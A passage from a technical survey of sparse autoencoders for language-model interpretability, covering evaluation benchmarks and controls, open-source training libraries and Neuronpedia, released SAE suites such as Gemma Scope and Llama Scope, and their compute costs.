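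The two papers supporting Matryoshka SAEs provide narrower evidence than two independent studies would. They share authors, and Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's measures and baseline SAEs on the same layer of the same model. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing the tested concepts less well. That explanation is plausible but untested.

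Some of SAEBench's measures are also weak. Sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, and Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. On several tasks, methods that don't use an SAE did better than all of the SAEs, so a high SAEBench rank on those tasks doesn't mean that an SAE is the best method.

### The random-transformer control

An interpretability score should be lower when the model has learned nothing to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. In one set, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used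 the model as it was before any training.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

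The noise control suggests that the plausible explanations come from latents for individual words. A random transformer receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and its random layers preserve much of that vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word, as Bricken and colleagues saw with their scrambled transformer. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The activity became more spread out in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens in the random models.

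The explanations may still be correct. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation by preserving the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe this correctly. But a good average score can't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. In that work, researchers checked latents against known facts about the board instead of checking whether someone could describe them.

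Researchers who claim that an SAE has found learned features should therefore train a second SAE, with the same settings and text, on a randomised copy of the model, and report both sets of scores. Keeping the trained embeddings in the copy makes the test stricter, because any difference must come from the layers above them. The control roughly doubles the compute needed to train and score the SAE. The scores should also include measures that can differ between the two models, such as how abstract the latents are, whether they recur across seeds, or how they affect the output. Loss recovered does not help here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

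### Benchmarks with known features

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data with 16,384 known features. Some of these features tend to appear together or form hierarchies, so the data can produce absorption as well as superposition. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real language models, including the gap between good reconstruction and good latents. It also revealed a new way that good reconstruction can mislead. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the latent that best fits the remaining error, improved their reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

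Chanin used these data to audit SAEBench's measures. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, and added an oracle that has the correct directions and activations by construction. He also included three deliberately broken SAEs: two with random weights (one adjusted to have a normal L0) and one with shuffled decoder directions. A sound measure should rank the oracle first and the broken SAEs last. This is a much clearer test than comparing designs on a language model, where nobody knows the right order.

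A design that does well on hierarchies may do badly on other data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on data whose known features were independent of one another. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none despite explaining much of the variance. The test contained no general features for nested training to protect, so it doesn't contradict the absorption results. It does show that preventing absorption is not enough to make an SAE find the right features.

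## Public libraries for training and browsing sparse autoencoders

Training 200 SAEs for one comparison, as Karvonen and colleagues did for SAEBench, is only practical with good shared code. Very little existed in 2023, and a researcher who wanted to train even one SAE had to write most of the program.

### Training an SAE in 2023

Nanda's replication of Bricken and colleagues' experiment gives a good idea of the work involved. He got a small language model and access to its neurons from TransformerLens, an existing library for reading and changing a model's activations. He wrote the rest himself:

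- a buffer that collects activations from many passages and shuffles them
- the training loop
- a rule for resetting latents that rarely fire
- measurements of the reconstruction error, the damage to the model's predictions and how often each latent fires

He needed the buffer because storing activations for all 2 billion training tokens would have taken about 16 TB at standard precision, more disk space than he had. His first few SAEs failed because the L1 penalty was too high and killed almost all the latents. Once everything worked, training took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

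His code also had a bug, which he reported himself. Each decoder direction was supposed to keep a length of one, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. After computing the gradient, the program should remove the part that points along the direction, take the step, and then rescale the direction to length one. Nanda left out the rescaling. A step of size s at right angles to a vector of length L gives a new length of

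√(L² + s²)

so every step makes the vector slightly longer. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 would stretch it from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Nanda said the bug might have affected his other results.

### The projects that took over

Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionary_learning in December 2023. They wanted SAEs for another project and couldn't find any, according to *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023). They copied Nanda's buffer and Bricken and colleagues' resampling, and read activations through nnsight, a library designed to run the same code on small models and on large ones split across several graphics cards. They also added a short learning-rate warm-up, because the optimiser's first few steps were leaving too many latents dead.

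Their first SAEs, for Pythia-70M, were rough. In the set with 32,768 latents, only 12% to 23% were alive, depending on the layer, probably because the L1 penalty was too large. Adam Karvonen later joined the project, according to the description of *dictionary_learning* by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller. The library grew to include Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, according to *dictionary_learning*, SourcePulse's summary of the repository.

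SAELens grew out of the code Joseph Bloom wrote for his GPT-2 small SAEs. piwheels' release list, *sae-lens*, dates the first package to 6 April 2024. An early description, SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, says the main aim was to let people with little expertise train SAEs. The library was still research code, and Bloom wrote that he had "no idea" whether its automatic tests were working. By December 2025 the project had 58 contributors, according to the repository page of Bloom, Tigges and colleagues' *SAELens* (2024).

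Version 6 of SAELens, from July 2025, was a major rewrite. According to the migration guide, the number of options had become confusing, especially for new users. The developers removed many of them and gave each SAE design its own settings, so a TopK SAE no longer came with options that only made sense for JumpReLU. They also separated SAE training from the code that runs language models, so users can train SAEs on other kinds of models, such as vision models.

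EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, created the repository for its sparsify library on 24 May 2024 (EleutherAI, *sparsify*, 2024). The library was originally called "sae". It follows Gao and colleagues' recipe and, by default, sets the learning rate with their inverse-square-root rule. It also trains transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

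OpenAI opened its repository *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) on 12 June 2024. It contains SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for their latents, and is more a companion to Gao and colleagues' paper than a library under continued development.

Callum McDougall wrote sae_vis to produce pages for browsing any SAE's latents, similar to those Bricken and colleagues had published for Anthropic's. One view shows the text on which a chosen latent fires most strongly, and the other shows which latents score highest on a chosen prompt. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented on the announcement, *SAE-VIS*, that the tool had saved the team from writing its own. In *SAE Visualizer*, McDougall (2024) says he no longer actively maintains sae_vis and points users to SAELens, which uses a modified copy.

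| Project | Public since | People behind it | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary_learning | December 2023 | Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen, Aaron Mueller | SAELens's developers were still copying fixes from it in October 2025 |
| SAELens | April 2024 | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong, David Chanin | version 6.43.0 in May 2026 |
| sae_vis | 2024 | Callum McDougall | accepts contributions, no active maintenance |
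| sparsify | May 2024 | EleutherAI | version 1.3.0 |
| OpenAI's repository | June 2024 | OpenAI | no changes from late July 2024 to at least March 2025 |

This list is not complete. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has its own library for training and viewing SAEs, which it describes in *Train Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

A library can save the language model's activations to disk once and reuse them, or run the language model again for every training run. Suppose running the model over the training text takes M units of compute, training one SAE on the results takes S, and the researcher wants to try N settings. The total is

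N(M + S) if each run recomputes the activations

M + NS if all runs share a stored copy

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about 6. An SAE with n latents and d-dimensional inputs has about 2dn parameters, so S is about 12dn operations per token. The table applies these estimates to ten settings, assuming four bytes per number.

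| | GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Running the language model, operations per token | 0.248 billion | 16.1 billion |
| Training one SAE, operations per token | 0.227 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Ten settings, recomputing | 4.75 billion | 225 billion |
| Ten settings, stored activations | 2.5 billion | 80 billion |
| Disk space per billion tokens | 3.1 TB | 16.4 TB |

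Storing activations cuts the compute by almost half for GPT-2 small and nearly two-thirds for Llama 3 8B. So it saves the most on large models, where it also takes the most disk space. The saving is smaller if the researcher stops the language model at the layer of interest. Reading many terabytes from disk also takes time.

EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library, sparsify, that recomputes activations during training, so it can handle very large models and datasets without storing any activations. EleutherAI acknowledges that this makes trying different settings slower, and storing activations is on its to-do list. It contrasts sparsify with libraries such as SAELens that store activations on disk. This is a little misleading, because SAELens normally runs the language model during training too. Storing activations is optional in SAELens, and its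 manual, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends it for experiments with settings when there is enough disk space.

Sparsify can also reduce recomputation by training SAEs for many layers during a single pass through the language model. One example command trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight graphics cards, with at most 48 GB of memory used on each. This helps researchers who want SAEs for the whole model but doesn't help much with comparing settings, because any width or learning rate they choose manually applies to every layer.

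### One session with SAELens

Most people who use SAELens probably never train an SAE. Its developers expected as much when they wrote version 6, and Decode Research's *SAELens* opens with instructions for loading one. The example is a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained by Google DeepMind on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With a passage of 128 tokens, a session goes as follows:

1. Load the SAE by giving the name of its release and its name within that release. SAELens downloads the weights.
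2. Run Gemma 2 2B on the passage and save the residual stream at layer 12. This gives 128 vectors of 2,304 numbers each.
3. Encode the vectors. Each token now has about 16,000 latent activations, nearly all of them zero.
4. Pick a token, list the latents that are not zero, and sort them by strength. Each latent's number is also its address on Neuronpedia, a website where one can look up what it responds to.
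5. Decode the latent activations, which gives 128 vectors of 2,304 numbers again.
6. Compare these with the originals by calculating the explained variance.

Step 6 may be the only way to notice a mistake in step 2. The SAE accepts any vector of 2,304 numbers, so activations from layer 11, or from a version of Gemma fine-tuned for chat, produce a list of active latents without an error message. The example code uses random numbers in place of activations to show the shapes. If the explained variance is far below the published figure for that SAE, the activations probably come from the wrong place or have the wrong scale.

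The comparison is best made without the start-of-text marker, because its vector can be large enough to dominate the total. A stricter check is to put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure the model's loss.

SAELens can take activations from TransformerLens, nnsight or the standard Hugging Face library, so researchers can use it without changing the rest of their code.

### Neuronpedia

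Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It began partly as an online game in which people wrote explanations for neurons and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and that half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed the game to focus on tools for researchers.

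A page for an SAE latent usually shows:

- passages on which the latent fires most strongly
- the output tokens that its decoder direction makes more or less likely
- its density, meaning the share of tokens on which it fires
- a short explanation, usually written by a language model
- a box for testing the latent on new text

Many people look only at a latent's strongest examples and its explanation, which can be very misleading. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens in a dataset and the page shows the top 20. If those 20 all concern one subject, we still don't know whether the other 9,980 do. The explanation has the same limitation if the language model that wrote it saw only the strongest examples.

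A latent's density, the share of tokens it fires on, gives a quick check on its explanation. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens and only a share q of tokens fit the explanation, then the explanation can account for at most q/p of the firings. A comment on Marks and Mueller's announcement describes a latent as firing on the line break after the "field of the invention" section of patent applications. Its density was 0.003, or about one token in 333. A patent application has only one such section and is usually much longer than 333 tokens, and most of the training text was not patents. The description may be right about the strongest examples, but it can account for only a small share of the latent's firings.

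An explanation can also be too broad, for example when absorption stops a "starts with L" latent from firing on "lion". Neuronpedia users can look for such gaps by entering examples that fit the explanation and seeing whether the latent fires.

The site also gives training details for SAEs. Neuronpedia's page for *2-MLP_32K-OAI*, one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, lists a passage length of 64 tokens. Bloom's SAEs for the same model became much worse on passages longer than the 128 tokens they were trained on, so anyone who wants to use OpenAI's SAE on longer text should first test it on text of that length.

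Lin published Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, along with more than 4 TB of data covering 11 models and over 60 million latents and other directions. By October 2026 its front page listed about 40 models, and SAEs were only part of what the site offered. Users can steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. They can also generate attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps a model took towards an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the public code for these graphs, which users can explore on Neuronpedia.

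Several of Neuronpedia's newer additions don't use SAEs. In May 2026, Neuronpedia announced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. In June, the site added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. People still add new SAEs, including some for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but researchers can now compare them with other methods on the same site.

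### Shared defaults and shared errors

A library's defaults matter because many users never change them. SAELens adopted much of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. Version 6 always uses Anthropic's method for initializing the decoder, starts the offset b at zero, and multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by its decoder length. The manual's main example for L1 SAEs also uses Anthropic's λ of 5 and learning rate of 0.00005. Using the same recipe makes results from different groups easier to compare, but Anthropic had never tested its choices separately. If one of them is unnecessary or harmful, many people will copy it without knowing.

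A library's advice can also lag behind research. The first SAELens package came with advice to turn on ghost gradients every time, although Anthropic had found by March 2024 that they no longer made a meaningful difference. Version 6 removed ghost gradients. The first package's advice also described learning-rate warm-up as important for avoiding dead latents, but the main example in the current manual turns it off.

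The changes to JumpReLU training were larger. Version 6 raised the default width of the window for estimating threshold gradients from 0.001 to 0.05, which makes the thresholds respond faster. A user who saw L0 barely move with the old default might have blamed the JumpReLU design rather than the setting.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have a default k of 100, whatever the model or layer. That is within Karvonen and colleagues' suggested range of 50 to 150, but below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for two models. Decode Research warns that the defaults may not suit real models and suggests copying the settings of a published SAE. Those settings are a sensible place to start, but copying them also copies their mistakes, such as training on passages that are too short.

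Public code helps people find errors. A reader found the ghost-gradient bug in Bloom's GPT-2 small release by the day after he published it, and it could have stayed hidden for much longer in private code. Marks and Mueller corrected the reconstruction errors they first reported, which were much too high. Having two libraries also helps. According to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), SAELens added Matryoshka SAEs on 13 October 2025, and its developers changed the code five days later to match dictionary_learning.

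Once one library copies another, however, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right. An error in the code for loading SAEs can also affect more people than an error in the training code, because it reaches those who only download SAEs. In September 2025, SAELens (2025) fixed a fault in how it converted older TopK SAEs when loading them. The SAEs themselves were fine, but results obtained with the affected versions of the library might be wrong.

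By May 2026, depscope's *sae-lens* had counted 239 versions of SAELens, an average of about two a week since the first release. A paper that uses the library should give the version number so that readers can tell which defaults and bugs applied.

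## Pretrained dictionaries released since 2024

Many of the first downloadable SAEs were for GPT-2 small. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* covered the residual stream, and Connor Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention layers. OpenAI's June 2024 set covers both of these and the outputs of the feedforward blocks. Researchers call a set of SAEs a suite when one group trains them with one recipe across many parts of a model and releases them together.

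Suites for more capable models soon followed. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) described Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models in August 2024. In October, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented a suite trained mainly at Fudan University for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAEs for Gemma 3, which came out in December 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Chinese Qwen family.

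| Suite | Language models | Layers and sites | Widths | Design | Training tokens per SAE | Main evaluations | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | all layers: attention, feedforward, residual stream | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK | – | reconstruction, model's loss, known properties, token patterns | MIT |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | all layers of 2B and 9B: attention, feedforward, residual stream | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU | 4 to 16 billion | reconstruction, model's loss, interpretability, text types, chat model | CC-BY-4.0 |
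| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | all layers: the same three, plus transcoders | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | – | reconstruction, model's loss, interpretability, long texts, chat model | – |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | all layers: the same three, plus transcoders | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | – | reconstruction, model's loss, interpretability, firing rates | CC-BY-4.0 |
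| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all layers: residual stream | about 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK | – | – | – |

OpenAI's GPT-2 suite covers the smallest language model of these, but its SAEs are fairly wide. Neuronpedia lists 131,072 latents for *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, about 170 times the residual stream's 768 dimensions. OpenAI trained the SAEs on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, so other groups can train comparable SAEs on the same data.

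### What Gemma Scope contains

Gemma Scope has SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B:

- the combined outputs of the layer's attention heads, before the final matrix that mixes them
- the output of the feedforward block, after normalisation
- the residual stream after both blocks have added to it

The standard widths at each site are 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and 16,384 and 131,072 latents for the 9B model, which has 42. With three sites per layer and two widths per site, that makes (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 combinations. A few residual-stream layers have more widths, including about 1 million latents at three layers of each model. For Gemma 2 27B, the suite has only residual-stream SAEs with 131,072 latents, at three of the 46 layers.

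Lieberum and colleagues trained most combinations several times with different values of the sparsity coefficient λ, so the release has more than 2,000 SAEs, or about five for each combination. This is useful because nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. A researcher who finds something with one SAE can check whether it also appears in a sparser or denser SAE at the same site.

The suite includes SAEs of six widths for studying feature splitting, each twice the last, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. They cover layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with matching values of λ. The narrowest SAEs had 4 billion training tokens and the others 8 billion, so they differ in more than width. By the scaling rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, an SAE with 524,288 latents needs about five times as many tokens as one with 32,768, so undertraining could explain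 part of any difference between the two.

All the SAEs share one learning rate and one window width for the threshold gradients. To make this possible, Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations at each site by a constant, much as Anthropic does. After training, they folded the constant into the SAE's weights, so users can pass in raw activations.

### How Google DeepMind stored and shared the activations

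Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 SAEs. Recomputing the activations for each run would have been very wasteful, so they saved them to disk at 32-bit precision. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, and those for all sites of the 2B and 9B models take up about 17 PiB. Adding the 27B model and the extra tokens used for the wider SAEs brought the total to about 20 PiB.

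They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days still typically costs at least ten times less than running the language model over the text again. Storage also let them change λ or retrain an SAE whenever they wanted. They say recomputing would make more sense for a group that had little disk space or slow disks, or that knew its exact settings in advance.

Reading the data fast enough was the next problem. An SAE with 131,072 latents processes a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about 91,000 vectors a second. Each vector from the 9B model has 3,584 numbers of four bytes, so the SAE needs

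91,000 × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.3 billion bytes per second

Five training runs at the same site would need to read five times as much data from disk as one run if each read it separately. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by putting servers between the disks and the runs. Each server reads its own slice of the data and keeps a buffer of batches for all the runs at that site, so one read from disk can supply several SAEs. If a run crashes or falls behind because its SAE is wider, the servers can reread the data and provide the batches it missed.

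As a result, SAEs at the same site were not always trained on the same data in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the speed was well worth it. But differences between the latents of two SAEs with different λ may not all come from λ, since changes in the data can also affect what an SAE learns.

### What Gemma Scope's evaluations found

Inserting an SAE raised the language model's loss more at the residual stream than at the attention or feedforward sites, although the SAEs missed a similar share of the variance at all three. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because an attention or feedforward block usually adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output changes the total little. The residual stream carries everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, so an error there does more damage. A smaller rise in loss at an attention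 site is therefore not evidence that the SAE there is better than one trained on the residual stream.

He et al. write that Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs generally did best on all their main scores. However, their plots agree with Gemma Scope on the model's loss. The SAEs increase it by at most about 0.01 at attention outputs and by much more on the residual stream.

Scores also depend on the text. In Gemma Scope, the reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and then rises quickly. It levels off after about 100 tokens at attention sites but keeps rising slowly on the residual stream. An evaluation on short passages will therefore give better scores than one on long passages. Among several types of text, the SAEs harmed the model's predictions least on mathematics exercises and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary debates. The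 training text was mostly English, which probably explains the Europarl result, and anyone using these SAEs on other languages should test them first.

Switching both the SAE and the language model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers barely changed the scores, so users can halve the memory they need.

Most people use language models tuned to follow instructions, but nearly all the SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on base models, which lack this tuning. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the base SAEs still work on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They had that model write 1,024 responses, then measured loss and explained variance with SAEs inserted into its residual stream. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model itself. The gap in explained variance was larger.

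They suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, and adds some new chat features that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base SAE that lacks these new features would explain less of the variance, but the loss would hardly change. This is plausible, but it is also a reason not to rely on the loss, because someone studying how a chat model refuses requests may need the features that the base SAE lacks.

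The comparison was also easier for the base SAEs than it sounds, because the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model had not seen real conversations either. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary documents placed between the markers that surround a user's message and the model's reply. SAEs trained on actual replies might have had a larger lead over the base SAEs.

Inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss on the users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so its predictions of the prompts have room to improve. A lower loss on this kind of text therefore doesn't mean that the SAE is more faithful.

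### Llama Scope

Llama Scope provides "256 SAEs" for a single model, with two widths at each of four places in all 32 layers. A quarter of them are transcoders for the feedforward blocks. All of them target an L0 of 50, so users can't use the suite to check a result at a different sparsity, as they can with Gemma Scope.

He and colleagues started from TopK and made three changes:

1. They rank latents by activation times decoder length, so the decoder directions don't have to stay at length one.
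2. They start training with 4,096 active latents per token and reduce the number to 50 over the first 10% of training.
3. After training, they replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that keeps 50 latents active on average, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

The value of the first change is unknown. The ordinary version, which fixes decoder directions at length one, explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but He and colleagues suspect a bug in their implementation of it. The second change made latents start firing sooner. Without it, some did not fire until about a third of the way through training, though the final error was the same either way. The third change had almost no effect on the scores.

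They used no extra loss to revive dead latents because few died. Their guideline allowed about 10% of latents to stay inactive over 100,000 tokens. That sample is so short that the inactive latents must include many that work but rarely fire.

The largest practical difference from Gemma Scope is that He and colleagues used a buffer like Bloom's instead of storing activations. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8,000 even at 16-bit precision. They report that a single Nvidia A100, a common data-centre graphics card, is enough to train an SAE for an 8B model this way, though each additional SAE width needs another pass through the language model.

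Llama Scope's training text came from SlimPajama, a public dataset, whereas Google's is proprietary. Other groups can therefore follow the Llama Scope recipe more closely than Google's, though the Llama Scope paper does not give the total number of training tokens.

The two suites' reconstruction scores are not comparable. Lieberum and colleagues use the usual baseline, the average activation. He and colleagues define explained variance as

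1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

which amounts to a baseline that always returns zero. If the average activation made up half of the total squared length, an SAE that returned only that average would score 50% by this formula and 0% by Gemma Scope's.

As in Gemma Scope, interpretability scores were similar across designs. GPT-4o rated 768 latents from TopK and L1 SAEs, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers also examined some of the latents themselves and could not interpret about 10% of them. Both checks used only the examples that activated each latent most strongly, so they can't show whether TopK's removal of weak activations makes a latent's meaning clearer.

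### Longer texts and chat models

He and colleagues trained on passages of at most 1,024 tokens and then tested two SAEs for layer 15 on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. (L0 can rise because the finished SAEs use a threshold instead of a fixed k.) The decline had mostly levelled off by the end. These SAEs did far better than the ones for GPT-2 small that failed beyond 128 tokens. Llama doesn't add a separate learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which probably helps.

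He et al. tested all 64 residual-stream SAEs on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4,000 real chats. Neither the model's loss nor L0 got clearly worse at any layer except the last. The wider SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one. He et al. rightly do not conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better, since the texts differ and predictions on chats may be less sensitive to errors in the activations.

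Results from both suites suggest that base SAEs are a reasonable starting point for a chat model. The evidence is mostly average loss on ordinary conversations, and neither test covered unusual behaviour such as deception.

### The suites of 2025 and 2026

Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at a target L0 of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model also have SAEs with other widths, up to about 1 million latents, and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. The suite adds transcoders for every layer and two kinds of multi-layer model for tracing computations spread across layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and more than 1 trillion trained parameters.

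The training changed to address known problems. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and a penalty on the distance from a chosen L0. A second penalty targets latents that fire too often, and McDougall and colleagues report that it can remove all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionaries easier to read, but Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents in the first Gemma Scope reflect real signals, such as position in the text. A dictionary without dense latents must represent these signals another way or omit them, so the first Gemma Scope is the better choice for studying them.

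Every base SAE now has a version for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues start from the base SAE and continue training it on replies that the chat model wrote to real users' prompts. Each latent in the new SAE can be compared with the base latent it started from, which makes it easy to see what changed. However, this shared starting point also makes similar latents weak evidence that the base and chat models represent the same features.

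*Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for only the base version of most models, but for Qwen3.5-27B it uses the instruction-tuned version. Most models have SAEs of a single width, with a choice of k = 50 or 100. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the narrower SAEs have k = 50 and the wider ones have k = 100, so users can't tell whether a difference between them comes from width or sparsity.

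Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 all have a target L0 of 150 or less, below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for two other models.

Having many public suites makes it easier to check a result on more than one model. For example, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested SAEs and transcoders for five model families.

### What it would cost to repeat one

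Based on the figures for Gemma Scope, training an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B takes roughly 195 chip-hours. The SAE trains on 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 1.95 million steps. At 45 milliseconds per step, training takes just over 24 hours on eight chips.

A small group would also have to produce the activations. Running a 9B model takes about 18 billion operations per token, compared with about 5.6 billion for training this SAE. If the activations come from halfway through the model, the group can stop the run there, which needs only about 9 billion. If the language model runs as efficiently as the SAE, that adds about 310 chip-hours, more than training the SAE takes.

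Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for the whole Gemma Scope suite. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10²², about 1,400 times as much as the single SAE. An estimate from the sizes and training tokens of all the SAEs, with five sparsity levels for each, gives a similar total of 5.8 × 10²².

The table assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

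| Job | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE with 131,072 latents, activations already stored | 195 | $390 |
| The same SAE, including the activations | 500 | $1,000 |
| One SAE with 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each of the 42 layers | 830 | $1,700 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 270,000 | $540,000 |

The third row assumes 4 billion tokens, as in Gemma Scope, and that all 42 SAEs train during one pass through the language model. Its estimate is probably too low, because Lieberum and colleagues found that moving data to the chips takes longer than the training step when SAEs are small. None of the estimates includes failed runs, tests of different settings or disk space. Even so, a university group could train a basic suite for a 9B model, but not one with every site, several widths and five levels of sparsity. Training all of Gemma Scope on eight chips would take nearly four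 years.

Training a suite on far fewer tokens reduces the compute further. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, the model card for one individual's release, describes SAEs with 40,960 latents for all 64 layers of a 27B model. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of computer code. Training all 64 took about 40% of the compute used for the single Gemma Scope SAE above. But a latent that should fire on one token in 10 million would have had about 11 training examples, so the suite probably misses most rare features.

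### What the releases leave out

The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope papers describe only finished SAEs. Without checkpoints from earlier in training, users can't see when a latent took on its meaning, when others died or whether absorption developed gradually. The small Qwen3.8 release, however, includes SAEs saved after both 50 million and 110 million training tokens. According to its card, the earlier ones work better on the model's reasoning text.

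SAEs retrained with different random seeds are almost as rare. Gemma Scope 2 includes them at its four selected layers, but for only one combination of width and L0. Users can measure how many latents reappear across seeds at that setting, but not whether the suite's wider or sparser SAEs are less stable. For the other suites, checking whether a latent depends on the seed requires training another SAE, with the resources described above.

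The largest gap is the lack of dictionaries for closed models. Gao and colleagues published a viewer for their largest GPT-4 SAE, but they released weights only for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Anthropic has not released the weights of its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders could do little with these weights anyway, because an SAE takes a model's activations as input, and the companies don't give access to the activations of their closed models. Outside researchers therefore work on open models, and only the developers of closed models can check whether the results also hold for closed models.

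## What researchers can study with a dictionary they did not train

Researchers can run any text through a released SAE, change a latent's activation and see how the language model responds, but they can't tell what the SAE would have learned with a different seed, training text or design.

| Question | What it takes |
|---|---|
| What text makes a latent fire? | one released SAE |
| What happens to the model's output when someone changes a latent? | one released SAE and the language model |
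| How do latents differ between layers, widths or levels of sparsity? | a suite |
| Which features did chat tuning add? | a dictionary trained at least partly on the chat model |
| Would another random seed give the same latents? | new training runs |
| How does the training text affect the latents? | new training runs |
| Does a new design work better? | new training runs for both the new and the old design |

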